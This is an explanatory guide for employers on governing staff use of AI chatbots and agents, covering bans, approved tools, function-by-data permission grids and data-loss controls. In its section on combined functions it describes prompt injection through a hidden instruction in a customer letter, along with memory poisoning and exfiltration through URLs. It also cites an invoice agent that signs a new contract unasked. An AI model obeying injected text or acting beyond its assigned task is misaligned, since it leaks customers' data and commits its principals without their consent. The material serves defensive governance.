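Few employers publish what happened after a ban, so the best-known evidence comes from a country. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the block late that month. Two economists compared programmers in Italy with programmers in neighbouring countries, using public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Italy:

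effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

If programmers everywhere slowed down before Easter, the subtraction removes the slowdown.

The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed about 8,200 GitHub users and reported that output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the country's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Output here means the chance that a user published a finished version of some software on a given day. That chance averaged 2.4% and fell by 1.2 percentage points, but only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The change in their total activity wasn't statistically significant.

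*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces an earlier version that had found a fall in output, and finds no significant effect on output overall. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries and compares the four working days before the block with the four after it. Italian programmers closed about a third fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs or tasks to be done. However, less experienced users, meaning those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something over the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes.

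One explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave novices faulty code and they couldn't spot the faults, though it may also have distracted them. Neither explanation is much help to an employer judging today's far better models. Italian programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, so the study measured the effect of losing one tool among several. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compares Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones, warns that users in the three countries may differ in ways that bias such comparisons.

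The findings on how people tried to get around the block are less dated. Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and subsided over the next three. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from, rose by about 9% that week. The searches show that many Italians were looking for a way around the block as soon as they were back at work, but not how many succeeded. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies forbid such tools on their own devices, so the workarounds may have happened mostly on personal ones. An employer's block would also push people toward personal devices, and a phone with its own data connection needs no special software to get around it.

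### A score that a ban can't win

In September 2026 Bello and Hastings, security researchers at Dakota State University, published a model that ranks five levels of governance for AI that staff use through personal accounts. They rank prohibition lowest and conclude that it leaves risk close to what it would be with no controls. This conclusion comes from their model, though an employer could easily mistake it for a finding about actual bans.

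Their model begins with seven kinds of security software, such as web filters that block listed sites and data loss prevention (DLP), which inspects content leaving a device and warns, blocks or logs. The share of the seven that an organisation runs determines how much of its exposure remains:

remaining gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven in use)

Bello and Hastings's model starts with a gap of 0.77, which assumes that existing AI risk frameworks lose three-quarters of their effectiveness when the account belongs to the employee. They define prohibition as a written ban with no software behind it, so its share is zero and its gap stays at 0.77. The highest level uses all seven and has a gap of 0.08.

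A ban could score better only if the definition changed. If the invented firm enforced its ban with a web filter, it would have one of the seven and a gap of about 0.67. If it ran all seven, its gap would be 0.08 whether it banned every chatbot or supplied one, because the formula doesn't count approved tools. The score therefore can't help anyone choose between banning and supplying.

Bello and Hastings acknowledge this limit. They call the model directional, say the values are assumptions where no published source exists, and leave training and approved tools out of the score because nobody can yet measure their effect. They also found that the order of the levels stayed the same when they varied the assumptions, but it had to, because each level adds software to the one below. They argue against a ban alone on separate grounds, that it doesn't address the employee's reason for using AI.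 The research on shadow IT supports that argument better than the score does.

### Does a supplied tool bring people back?

A company account changes how an AI provider may use the data employees enter. In 2023 OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into the consumer version of ChatGPT, but it promised business subscribers that it would not train on their data by default, as Gordon reports. The employer can also see who has an account and close it when that person leaves.

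Large employers now supply chatbots widely. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, told an industry event that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the biggest US federal agencies gave at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more staff, FedScoop reported. That figure measures access, so it doesn't show how many of those employees use the chatbot or how many have closed personal accounts they had before.

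Records of account use suggest that supplied tools gain a larger share of AI users without necessarily reducing the number of people who use AI outside them. In Verizon's data, the share of AI users using personal accounts fell slightly between the 2025 and 2026 editions, but by the earlier estimate, the number of employees using them nearly tripled because AI use had spread. A company that tracked only the share would have missed this increase.

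The invented firm could learn more by introducing its chatbot in stages and applying the Italian study's subtraction. It first gives company accounts to a randomly chosen half of its departments. Suppose 25% of staff in each half used an unapproved tool or account in the month before. Six months later, the figure is 29% in the departments with the chatbot and 36% in the others.

effect of the chatbot = (29 − 25) − (36 − 25) = −7 points

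Unapproved use rose by four percentage points in the departments where the firm supplied a chatbot. Without the chatbot it would probably have risen by 11, so the chatbot kept about 350 of the 5,000 people in those departments from using unapproved tools. Because each group had only a few departments, the difference could be due to chance, and the firm should check that it persists before attributing it to the chatbot.

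### When the supplied tool is worse

Staff compare the company's tool with the one on their phone. Suppose the invented firm's chatbot saves a complaint handler six minutes a letter and a consumer chatbot saves ten. A handler who writes five letters a day loses 20 minutes a day by using only the firm's chatbot. That adds up to roughly 73 hours over a working year, or nearly two weeks' work, and some handlers will use the consumer chatbot anyway.

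An employer can end up with a worse tool by building its own, by buying a cheap licence with an older model, or by making staff ask twice before they may use it, as FinCo did with its gated internal tool. Samsung's in-house assistant, Gauss, connects to the company's internal systems, which the outside tools did not. Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday* describes how the device division kept Gauss for that reason when, after a trial, it let staff choose among three outside products. A company tool can be worse than the consumer one at some things if it is good enough at the tasks people do most. A firm can check this by giving 20 employees the same five real tasks with each tool and asking which result they would send.

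Even with a better tool, habit and the fear of being judged will keep some people on personal accounts. The firm should state plainly who can read conversations in the company tool and why, since an employee who expects a manager to read everything has a good reason to keep using a personal account.

### Personal agents

Personal agents make each of the four choices harder. These are AI agents that people set up for themselves, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, and that work through whatever accounts their owner connects. A handler might connect one to the company mailbox to sort complaints overnight. A chatbot's provider receives the letters the handler pastes in, perhaps five a day, whereas an agent's provider may gain access to every message in the mailbox, and the agent may be able to send replies under the handler's name. An employer that could tolerate a few careless pastes has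 much less reason to tolerate an agent with that access.

Blocking websites doesn't stop an AI agent that an employee has connected to a work mailbox. The agent usually runs on the provider's computers and reads the mailbox over the internet, so the traffic never crosses the firm's network. The effective place to stop it is the firm's account system, where administrators can require their approval before any outside app reads mail, files or calendars. This works even if the employee set up the agent on a phone at home.

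It fails when the agent works in a browser where the handler is already signed in, because the account system records the agent's activity as an ordinary visit by the handler. The firm can partly address this by allowing sign-ins only from computers it manages, though that would annoy people who read work email on their phones.

Staff may already have granted many such permissions, and cancelling them all overnight would break things that some teams depend on. The firm would cause less damage by asking each owner what the app does and setting a date after which unexplained permissions end. The answers would also show which tasks people want an agent for, which the firm needs to know before it supplies one with narrower powers.

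### When a ban is justified

A ban makes sense where entering information into an AI tool is itself the harm, because finding out afterwards is too late. Classified government work is the clearest case. A ban is also easiest to enforce there, because the work takes place on separate networks with no access to consumer chatbots.

The choice is less obvious for legal work. Bello and Hastings recount *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which a court ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected case strategy that a defendant had typed into a consumer AI assistant. These protections normally keep such material from the other side. A legal department would be right to forbid personal accounts for case material. The ruling concerned a consumer tool, so the firm's lawyers would still have to decide whether a company account with a confidentiality clause is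 safe enough.

Sometimes a vendor won't accept the terms needed to handle the data. US hospitals need a particular contract before an outside company handles patient records, and consumer chatbot providers generally don't sign it. A hospital should forbid using those tools with patient records until it has a vendor that will sign the contract.

In each of these cases, the ban should cover only the data or people that the reason for it applies to. If 60 people at the invented firm handle litigation, a rule about their case files doesn't restrict the other 9,940 employees. The firm should explain the reason for the rule so that people can apply it to situations the rule doesn't mention. It should also provide another way to do the forbidden task, even a slow one, such as a model that runs on the firm's own computers. The ban should expire on a set date unless someone renews it.

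A ban also needs controls on the data. In 2026 an employee of an American community bank used a personal account and a personal device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the leak to the securities regulator, blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data, according to Bello and Hastings. The block would not have stopped this employee, who used a personal device, but tighter access to the records might have.

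Finally, staff need to be able to report a mistake. Someone who has just pasted a client list into a chatbot is the only person who knows, and prompt action can limit the damage, for instance by deleting the conversation and warning the client. Many will say nothing if admitting the mistake could get them fired, as Samsung's memo threatened.

### Signs that a ban has only hidden use

The clearest sign that a ban is hiding AI use is a fall in network records that an anonymous survey doesn't match. Suppose the invented firm bans and blocks all chatbots. The number of employees reaching AI services from company devices falls from 4,500 a month to 300, and the security team reports a 93% reduction. But in anonymous surveys, the share of staff who say they use AI for work falls only from 45% to 38%, which is 3,800 people. The ban has stopped about 700 people and moved about 3,500 to places the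 security team can't see. If some respondents lied because they now feared punishment, the ban has stopped fewer people and hidden more.

Surveys can also show the fear directly. If a direct question and a list experiment gave similar estimates of AI use before the ban and now differ by 20 percentage points, people have started hiding their use.

Other signs of continued AI use turn up in records the firm keeps for different reasons. Staff may start emailing documents to their private addresses so that they can open the text on a device that isn't blocked, and data loss prevention (DLP) software can flag those emails. Network traffic may go to obscure AI services that the block list missed. Requests for AI tools may drop to nothing in a team whose competitors all use them. Output may also stay at the level it reached with AI. If the complaints team answered 40 letters a day before it had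 chatbots, 55 with them and still 55 two months after the ban, somebody should ask how, without punishing the team for its answer.

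## Approving what a tool can do instead of each use

An employer that supplies a chatbot controls its settings, so it can decide once which functions the chatbot has and which staff get them, then let people do any task within those limits. This is called capability-level control, which means permitting or refusing functions such as reading files, running code or sending email, whatever the task. At the invented firm, a complaint handler could summarise a letter and a colleague could translate one without asking for approval.

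A tool's functions make good pre-approved categories because people rarely disagree about them. Reviewers may disagree about whether a task counts as "drafting", but they can check whether a chatbot can send email.

The committee still has to list the tool's functions, rate each one, set defaults for each role, have administrators enforce those defaults, and reopen a decision when the vendor adds a function.

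### Which functions change the risk

| Function | What can go wrong | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the model's own knowledge | Somebody relies on a wrong answer | Yes, until somebody acts on it |
| Read uploaded files | The vendor receives the contents, and a file may contain hidden instructions | Partly, if the vendor deletes the file |
| Search the web | Search terms leave the firm, and pages may contain false claims or hidden instructions | Not once the terms have left |
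| Remember between conversations | Details of one customer's case turn up in another's | Yes, if somebody notices and deletes the memory |
| Run code | A faulty program alters or deletes files | Yes in an isolated environment, often not elsewhere |
| Read through connectors | The tool can reach everything its user can open, far more than anyone would paste | Not if the data get out |
| Act in other systems, with or without confirmation | The tool sends a wrong message, payment or change | Often not, and without confirmation it can repeat the mistake many times |

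An analyst can rate each function by its reach (what data, systems and outside destinations it opens up) and by how easily the firm could reverse a mistake. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, suggests also identifying the worst outcome a tool can complete before somebody makes another independent decision. A chatbot that drafts replies needs a person to send them, but it has already read the customer's file by then, and refusing the reply doesn't undo that. A firm that treats every read-only function as harmless will therefore underrate the risk of connectors.

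Acting in other systems deserves the most attention because it is spreading quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Each tool is a single function an agent can call, such as searching tickets or transferring money. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into those that read data, analyse it or change something, and human checkers agreed with 81% of the labels in a sample. Over those 16 months, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of use.

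"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could match for about a fifth of the packages that contain the tools. Each download counts as one use of every tool in the package, even if nobody runs them. Most of the downloads are for software development, and the count leaves out connectors that a chatbot's vendor has built in. The 65% is therefore good evidence about what developers install for their agents, but it doesn't measure how often office staff let a chatbot act.

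Much of the growth came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer, which don't fit into a list of functions. An agent that can click on anything can search, read the mailbox, send messages and make payments, all through one permission. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, whereas a browser tool can download either a file someone needs or malware. The hypothetical firm should treat browser control as permission to act in every system where the user is signed in, and leave it off for most staff.

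### The firm's grid

A function's risk also depends on the data it handles. Suppose the example firm sorts its data into four classes: public, internal, confidential (such as customers' letters) and restricted (such as medical records and litigation files). It treats typing and uploading as one function because the same words reach the same vendor either way. That leaves six functions, so the firm has 24 decisions to make, one for each combination of function and data class.

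| Function | Public | Internal | Confidential | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from typed or uploaded text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named roles |
| Search the web | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Remember between conversations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Run code | Yes | Yes | Named roles | No |
| Read through connectors | Yes | Yes | Named roles | No |
| Act in other systems | If confirmed | If confirmed | Named roles, if confirmed | No |

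The committee refuses web search with confidential data because a search could send a customer's name to a website the firm's contract doesn't cover. It refuses memory because a detail from one customer's complaint could appear in a reply to another. It lets only named roles run code on confidential data, since the analysts who add up refunds across thousands of cases need to and most other people don't. Their code runs in an isolated environment with no internet access.

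A tool's actions need confirmation even when they use only public data. Publishing the wrong price on the firm's website reveals no secrets, but customers may insist on paying that price.

The committee would need 25 months to review the 500 proposals that 5% of staff could submit in a year. At the same speed, it could fill in the grid in about five weeks. But each cell deserves more time than a proposal, because a wrong cell can affect all 10,000 employees, while a wrong decision about one proposal affects one team. If a cell took three times as long as a proposal, the grid would take about three and a half months. The committee would also have to update the grid as vendors add functions. If one new function arrived each month and added a row of four cells, the committee would have 48 more decisions to make each year, a fifth of its capacity. That is still far less work than reviewing 500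 proposals, and staff don't wait while the committee does it.

### Turning the grid into settings

Each cell pairs a function with a class of data, but vendors' switches mostly turn functions on or off by role. The firm can work around this by setting each role's limits to suit the most sensitive data it handles every day. Complaint handlers work with confidential letters, so they get no web search and no memory, and must use an ordinary search engine even for questions that involve no confidential data. The marketing team works mostly with public material, so it gets both.

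Anthropic suggests similar roles for organisations that use Claude. In its example, engineers get chat, code execution and Anthropic's coding and office agents; researchers get chat, web search, memory and shared projects; and business staff get only chat, web search and projects. Anthropic says an administrator has to switch a function on for the whole organisation before roles can control who gets it. Roles have separate settings for running code, memory and web search.

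OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* describes a similar system for large organisations. Each custom role sets a function to On, Off or Default, and Default copies the setting for the whole workspace. Connectors, which OpenAI calls apps, have finer controls. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate controls for who may use an app, what the app may do, and when ChatGPT has to ask first. Anthropic explains that administrators in Claude choose which groups get each connector and control each of its write and delete functions separately.

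| Decision in the grid | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or No for a role | On, Off or Default for each function | A switch for the organisation, then one for each role |
| A connector for named roles | Roles assigned to each app | Groups assigned to each connector |
| Reading without acting | Read actions on, write actions off | Write and delete functions set to "Blocked" |
| Acting only if confirmed | "Allow read actions", which makes ChatGPT ask before changes | Write and delete functions set to "Needs approval" |

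These settings can produce results that the committee didn't intend. In ChatGPT, a person's ordinary roles add up, so a role that allows a function overrides another that turns it off. For example, the complaints role might have web search off, but a handler might also join a group of AI enthusiasts whose role has it on. That handler can then search the web with a customer's letter open. The exception is Lockdown Mode, a stricter kind of role. Its limits on web access and similar functions apply whatever the person's other roles allow. The example firm could also avoid most of these surprises if it turned risky functions off for the whole workspace, left them at Default in most roles, and switched them on only in the few roles that need them.

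Agents that staff build inside ChatGPT are another gap. OpenAI notes that the app permissions apply to conversations, while the person who builds a Workspace Agent decides which actions it may take and when it asks its users for approval. The committee therefore also has to decide who may build one.

A connector gives a chatbot its user's access. Anthropic says that Claude can open only what the member could open in a connected service. This limits what the chatbot can reach, but it makes old mistakes in permissions more serious. If nobody removed a handler's access to the personnel files after a change of job, a chatbot that searches everything will find them, even if the handler has forgotten they exist.

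A written instruction such as "never send email" is a poor substitute for a setting that blocks the action. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, recommends access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool rather than prompts that tell it not to. An organisation can also build its own controls where the vendor's settings fall short. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a healthcare organisation that put its own software between staff and its language models to log every interaction and filter out policy violations.

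An administrator should then test the settings by creating a test account for each role and trying both a permitted action and a forbidden one. This takes an afternoon and finds mistakes, such as overlapping roles, that people could miss when reading the grid.

### When the vendor adds a function

An update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. OpenAI's security guide advises keeping new abilities out of use until the connector's owner has reviewed them. In ChatGPT, administrators can choose in advance whether to allow all new actions an app gains, only new reading actions, or none. The invented firm should choose none for a connector to customer records, because even a new way of reading could expose more data.

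The setting has limits. Some apps don't offer it, and it affects only actions that arrive later, so anything already switched on stays on.

Default settings can also depend on which subscription an organisation bought. ChatGPT Business, which suits smaller firms, generally has apps on by default, while ChatGPT Enterprise leaves most new ones off. For example, OpenAI has moved its functions for editing Google documents, spreadsheets and slides into its Google Drive app. These functions are on by default in Business but off in Enterprise until an administrator enables them. So two firms with the same written policy for the same chatbot could end up with different functions.

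Someone has to check for changes to the chatbot itself, such as a new kind of memory. OpenAI advises Enterprise customers to review their settings regularly and to audit the apps they have enabled, especially those that can write or reach the outside world. At the invented firm, an administrator could compare the settings page with the grid on the first Monday of each month, send any new function to the committee, and keep it off until the committee decides.

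### Functions that are safe apart and dangerous together

Approving a tool's functions one at a time can produce a dangerous combination. The usual danger is prompt injection, an attack in which an AI tool reads text containing instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a customer's letter includes a line in tiny white type that tells an AI assistant to look up other customers' bank details and put them in its reply. If the assistant can read the letter, open the complaints system and send replies by itself, the letter's writer may receive those details.

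Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a short check for this. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse such attacks, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The six functions in the grid can be on or off in 64 combinations, and with the rule the committee doesn't have to discuss each one.

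The complaints assistant can satisfy the rule only if a handler confirms each reply before it goes out. Anyone can write a complaint, so the firm can't restrict the input to trusted senders, and the assistant can't answer without the customer's file. That leaves only the third property to restrict. If the firm later drops the confirmation to save time, the assistant has all three properties and no supervision, even if nothing else in the grid changes.

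Web search is easy to misjudge because it can supply two of the properties at once. The pages it finds are untrusted input, and a request for a page can carry data out, hidden in the web address. Meta's example of a travel assistant deals with this by letting the agent open only addresses that came from trusted sources, and none that it made up. OpenAI's security guide similarly warns that an agent that can run commands and has unrestricted internet access can bypass controls on its other functions. This is why the firm's analysts run their code offline.

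The rule counts properties within one session, so it is weaker for a chatbot with memory. Such a chatbot could read a hidden instruction on Monday, store it, and follow it on Tuesday in a session that looks safe. OpenAI includes this kind of memory poisoning in its list of attacks to test. The firm should count the properties across all sessions that share a memory.

Meta says its rule addresses the worst results of prompt injection and doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. One of its examples, a coding agent that works on live systems but reads only trusted material, passes the rule but could still delete the wrong database without an attacker. Meta also warns that a user may confirm an action without looking. IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond to its requests. Response times are useful because a handler who approves a page-long reply after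 two seconds hasn't read it.

### How published frameworks limit agents

The grid has one option for supervised action, "if confirmed", but agents can work at several levels of autonomy. The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes four levels and illustrates each with the same task, arranging a meeting.

| Scope | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Finds times when everyone is free, and a person books one |
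| 2. Prescribed agency | Proposes a time and sends the invitations after a person approves |
| 3. Supervised agency | Chooses a time and sends the invitations once a person has asked for a meeting |
| 4. Full agency | Notices in the notes that people agreed to meet, and arranges it without being asked |

The firm's "if confirmed" matches scope 2. The matrix gives a committee and its engineers a shared vocabulary, but it ranks agents by how freely they can act and leaves out how much damage they could do. For example, a scope 4 scheduler may send an unwanted invitation, while a scope 2 payments agent with an inattentive approver may lose a lot of money.

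Singapore's framework for agentic AI separates an agent's action-space, meaning the tools and permissions it has, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides its own steps. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presented the first version as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents, and IMDA updated the framework in May. Factors that make harm worse include access to sensitive data and outside systems, the ability to write as well as read, and irreversible actions. Autonomy, complicated tasks and exposure to untrusted outside systems make harm more likely. Approval should come before irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as payments and permanent deletions.

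IMDA's examples are companies' accounts of their own practice. Dayos, which sells business automation, replaced its IT request system with an agent. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer checks a sample afterwards |
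| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Finds the cause and proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos reports that it saved $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rate. Its claim that everything in the largest group is reversible is also doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reverse the reset, but the impostor keeps any information they read in the meantime.

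The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts AI agents into five levels. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light procedure, those in the middle need an established impact assessment, and those at the highest need a review of the company's IT architecture. By default, MSD also confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's product. This rule prevents many risky combinations without anyone having to list them, and the invented firm could adopt it without hiring a specialist.

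Neither company relies on functions alone. Dayos treats an access request differently from a change to permissions, even though both can change who has access to a system. Under IMDA's framework, organisations likewise start by judging whether a use case suits an agent at all, and consider how much error the field can tolerate. Limits on functions reduce the number of uses that need separate approval, but IMDA still expects organisations to judge what an agent is for.

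### What limits on functions miss

The grid doesn't take purpose into account. It lets a recruiter upload 300 job applications and ask for a ranking, just as it lets a colleague upload ten articles and ask for a newsletter. No setting in the administrator's console distinguishes the two. A stricter grid wouldn't help much, since switching off file reading for recruiters would also stop them summarising interview notes. The firm still has to review uses like ranking applicants separately.

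Purpose matters for agents too. In an example from OpenAI's security guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing isn't interrupted. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the agent's limit, so every control permits the payment. But the renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. The guide recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. This works for an agent with one job, but a general-purpose assistant has no fixed task to compare its actions with.

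Limits on functions also apply only to tools that the firm administers, so the grid has no effect on an unapproved agent on a laptop. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's claim that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI use. The vendor sells software for finding the rest, so the figure may be too high or too low, but no setting in an approved chatbot would change the share they see.

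Both providers let a company limit what personal accounts can connect to. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your enterprise* describes a setting that stops Claude accounts outside the company from connecting to services such as Gmail and Slack with a company email address. OpenAI has a similar restriction, but large customers have to request it from support, and it doesn't disconnect accounts that are already connected. Each setting covers only the provider's own chatbot and certain services. Neither would stop the complaint handler from pasting a letter into a personal account or connecting the mailbox to a third company's agent.

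A strict grid can also make the approved chatbot less useful than a free one on an employee's phone, particularly for the complaints team, which can't use web search or memory. The committee should ask the team which restrictions get in its way before finalizing the column for confidential data, and ask again after a few months.

### Signs that the limits have stopped working

The clearest sign that approval is failing is a function that is switched on without a committee decision. Every quarter, an administrator can list each function that is on, with the date the committee approved it. A function with no date is on because the vendor made it the default or an administrator changed a setting without asking. If a third of the functions have no date, the vendor is setting much of the firm's policy.

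When staff complain without naming a particular rule, that is another sign that they don't know what their chatbot is allowed to do. If they can't say whether it is allowed to read the shared drive, they will either avoid a function they are allowed to use or try everything and treat whatever works as approved. The firm can check by asking 20 people in different departments what their version of the chatbot can do and comparing their answers with the settings for their roles.

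Exceptions can also outnumber the rules. Suppose that a year after the firm filled in its 24 cells, administrators have granted 60 exceptions, each with its own form and approver. The firm is approving one use at a time again, but the record is now in the chatbot's settings, where it is harder to read than the old register. The committee can usually tell from the exceptions which cells are wrong. If 40 of the 60 let people in finance run code on confidential data, the committee should add that function to the finance role and delete those exceptions. The other 20 need expiry dates, like any approval.

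## Controlling which data reaches an AI tool

The grid of functions lets complaint handlers give confidential letters to the invented firm's chatbot, but it doesn't affect what they paste into a personal account. Data-flow control instead determines which kinds of data may go to an AI tool, whatever the task. The firm decides which tools may receive each of its four classes of data and installs software that checks text as it leaves a laptop.

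### Sorting the data

Universities publish some of the clearest rules of this kind. The University of Arizona's *AI Tools & Data Use Guide* lists which data each tool may receive. Part of it looks like this:

| Tool | Public | Internal | Restricted | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria, one of the university's own tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| U of A GenAI, another of its own tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
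| Copilot, Gemini or Zoom's assistant under the university's licence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others without that licence, free or paid | Yes | No | No | No |

Gemini appears in two rows because the rule depends on which account a person uses. People with a paid personal subscription may not enter any kind of data that is barred from the free version.

A firm can't simply copy such a table. *Using AI Tools with University Data*, from Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Texas, lists Microsoft's Copilot Chat as available for restricted data, but Arizona doesn't allow restricted data in Copilot. The two universities may have different contracts or define "restricted" differently. SMU also warns that a tool's absence from its table doesn't mean the tool is approved for private or restricted data.

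These controls only work if staff and software know which class a document belongs to. In *Data Classification Practices*, a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) divide the work into discovering files, identifying what is in them and labelling them. They note that organisations may not know where all their data is. They also ran commercial tools over 25,884 files of invented patient data. One tool marked 12,431 files as high for privacy and 10,363 as high for health information. Another put every kind of data it looked for into one category, "sensitive personal". A third graded files by how many sensitive items they contained, so it could rank a list of 300 addresses above a letter about one customer's cancer.

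Newhouse and colleagues' project did not cover labelling errors, so their test shows that the tools can process a large collection but not how often the labels are right. The invented firm could check this by having two people independently label the same 200 files and comparing their labels with the tool's. It could also have the complaints system mark everything it exports as confidential, which would leave less labelling to handlers, who may skip it when they are in a hurry.

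### One customer list and four places to stop it

Suppose a complaints handler has a spreadsheet with the names, addresses and account numbers of 300 customers who complained in October. The handler pastes the rows into ChatGPT in a browser, using a personal account, and asks for the most common complaints.

Endpoint data loss prevention (DLP) software, which runs on the laptop itself, could act first. According to Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention*, it can block people from copying text out of a protected file while still letting them move text within it. If the copy succeeds, the software can check the text again when someone pastes it. This second check is based only on the pasted text, not on how the source file was classified, so it can catch a list from an unlabelled spreadsheet but may miss a paragraph of confidential strategy that contains no recognisable pattern.

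A browser control reads the prompt itself, including anything the handler types. In Microsoft's example, a rule for a finance team stops prompts containing bank account numbers from reaching ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Copilot, and emails the security team at each match. The rule would miss a list of names and email addresses, so the invented firm would have to add its own account number format. When the rule is set to block, the team it covers also can't open Firefox, or Chrome without Microsoft's extension, on those laptops.

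A web gateway inspects traffic between the laptop and the internet. Microsoft's *Use Network Data Security to help prevent sharing sensitive information* describes a gateway rule, still in preview, for AI apps. The rule's advantage is that it covers browsers, applications, add-ins and APIs (interfaces that programs use to exchange data). A gateway has to decrypt traffic to inspect prompts, so it may also expose private messages.

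A company proxy sits between staff and the model behind the firm's own chatbot, so this paste, which went to a personal account, would not have passed through it. If the handler had used the company chatbot, the proxy could have replaced each name with "Customer 1", "Customer 2" and so on, and the model could still have counted the complaints. FinCo's internal tool masked personal information in this way. The healthcare organisation that van der Meulen and colleagues describe also uses its proxy to check the model's answers for made-up content.

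| Control | What it inspects | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint DLP | Copying, pasting and uploads on the laptop | Log, warn or block | Laptops the firm hasn't enrolled |
| Browser control | The prompt | Log or block | Other browsers, unless the firm blocks them |
| Web gateway | Network traffic from browsers and other programs | Log or block | Traffic that doesn't pass through it |
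| Company proxy | Prompts and answers in the firm's own tool | Log, mask or block | Every other tool |

The laptop and browser controls are best suited to stopping staff from pasting data into personal accounts, while the proxy is best suited to making the company chatbot safer. A firm that can afford only one should first check whether its staff mostly use personal accounts or the company chatbot.

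### What the contract covers

Once the list has left the company, only the provider's terms limit what happens to it, and an employer has no say in the terms of a personal account.

| Question | Company account | Personal account |
|---|---|---|
| May the provider train models on the text? | The contract can forbid it | Depends on the consumer terms and the employee's settings |
| How long does the provider keep it? | The firm can often set or negotiate the period | Depends on the consumer terms and what the employee deletes |
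| Where does the provider store it? | The contract can name a region | The provider decides |
| Who has the history when the employee leaves? | The firm | The employee |

One of the Australian leaders Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed said that after pasting customer data into ChatGPT, "you'll have customers sitting in your history".

EU and UK data protection law requires an employer to have a written contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf. The contract must limit the processor to the employer's instructions and require it to delete or return the data when the service ends. The law also restricts sending personal data to countries without adequate protection. An employee who pastes a customer list into a personal AI account could therefore put the firm in breach, even if nobody at the provider reads it.

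A court order can also override a vendor's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order covered consumer accounts and its small-team plan but not its Enterprise customers. The obligation ended that September. A firm should find out which terms would still apply under a court order, and ask for the shortest retention period it can work with.

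Employers also take on duties when they keep an AI tool's output. The University of Arizona warns that a saved answer about an identifiable student may become an official education record, which the student can request. It advises staff to remove identifying details before using the tool and delete the chat afterwards.

### Two wrong alerts for every right one

Suppose the invented firm's staff send 100,000 prompts a day, and 1% of them contain data that shouldn't go to the tool receiving it. The firm buys a detector that catches 95% of those prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the other prompts.

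sensitive prompts = 100,000 × 1% = 1,000

true alerts = 1,000 × 95% = 950

false alerts = 99,000 × 2% = 1,980

share of alerts that are right = 950 / (950 + 1,980) ≈ 32%

Two out of three of the detector's alerts are mistakes, even though it catches most sensitive prompts and wrongly flags only a small share of harmless ones. Harmless prompts outnumber sensitive ones by 99 to 1, so the false alerts outnumber the correct ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

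The security team would need about 146 hours a day, or nearly 20 full-time people, to spend three minutes on each of the 2,930 alerts. Each employee would see an alert roughly every three or four working days, and most of these would be false alarms. The detector would also miss 50 sensitive prompts a day without anyone knowing.

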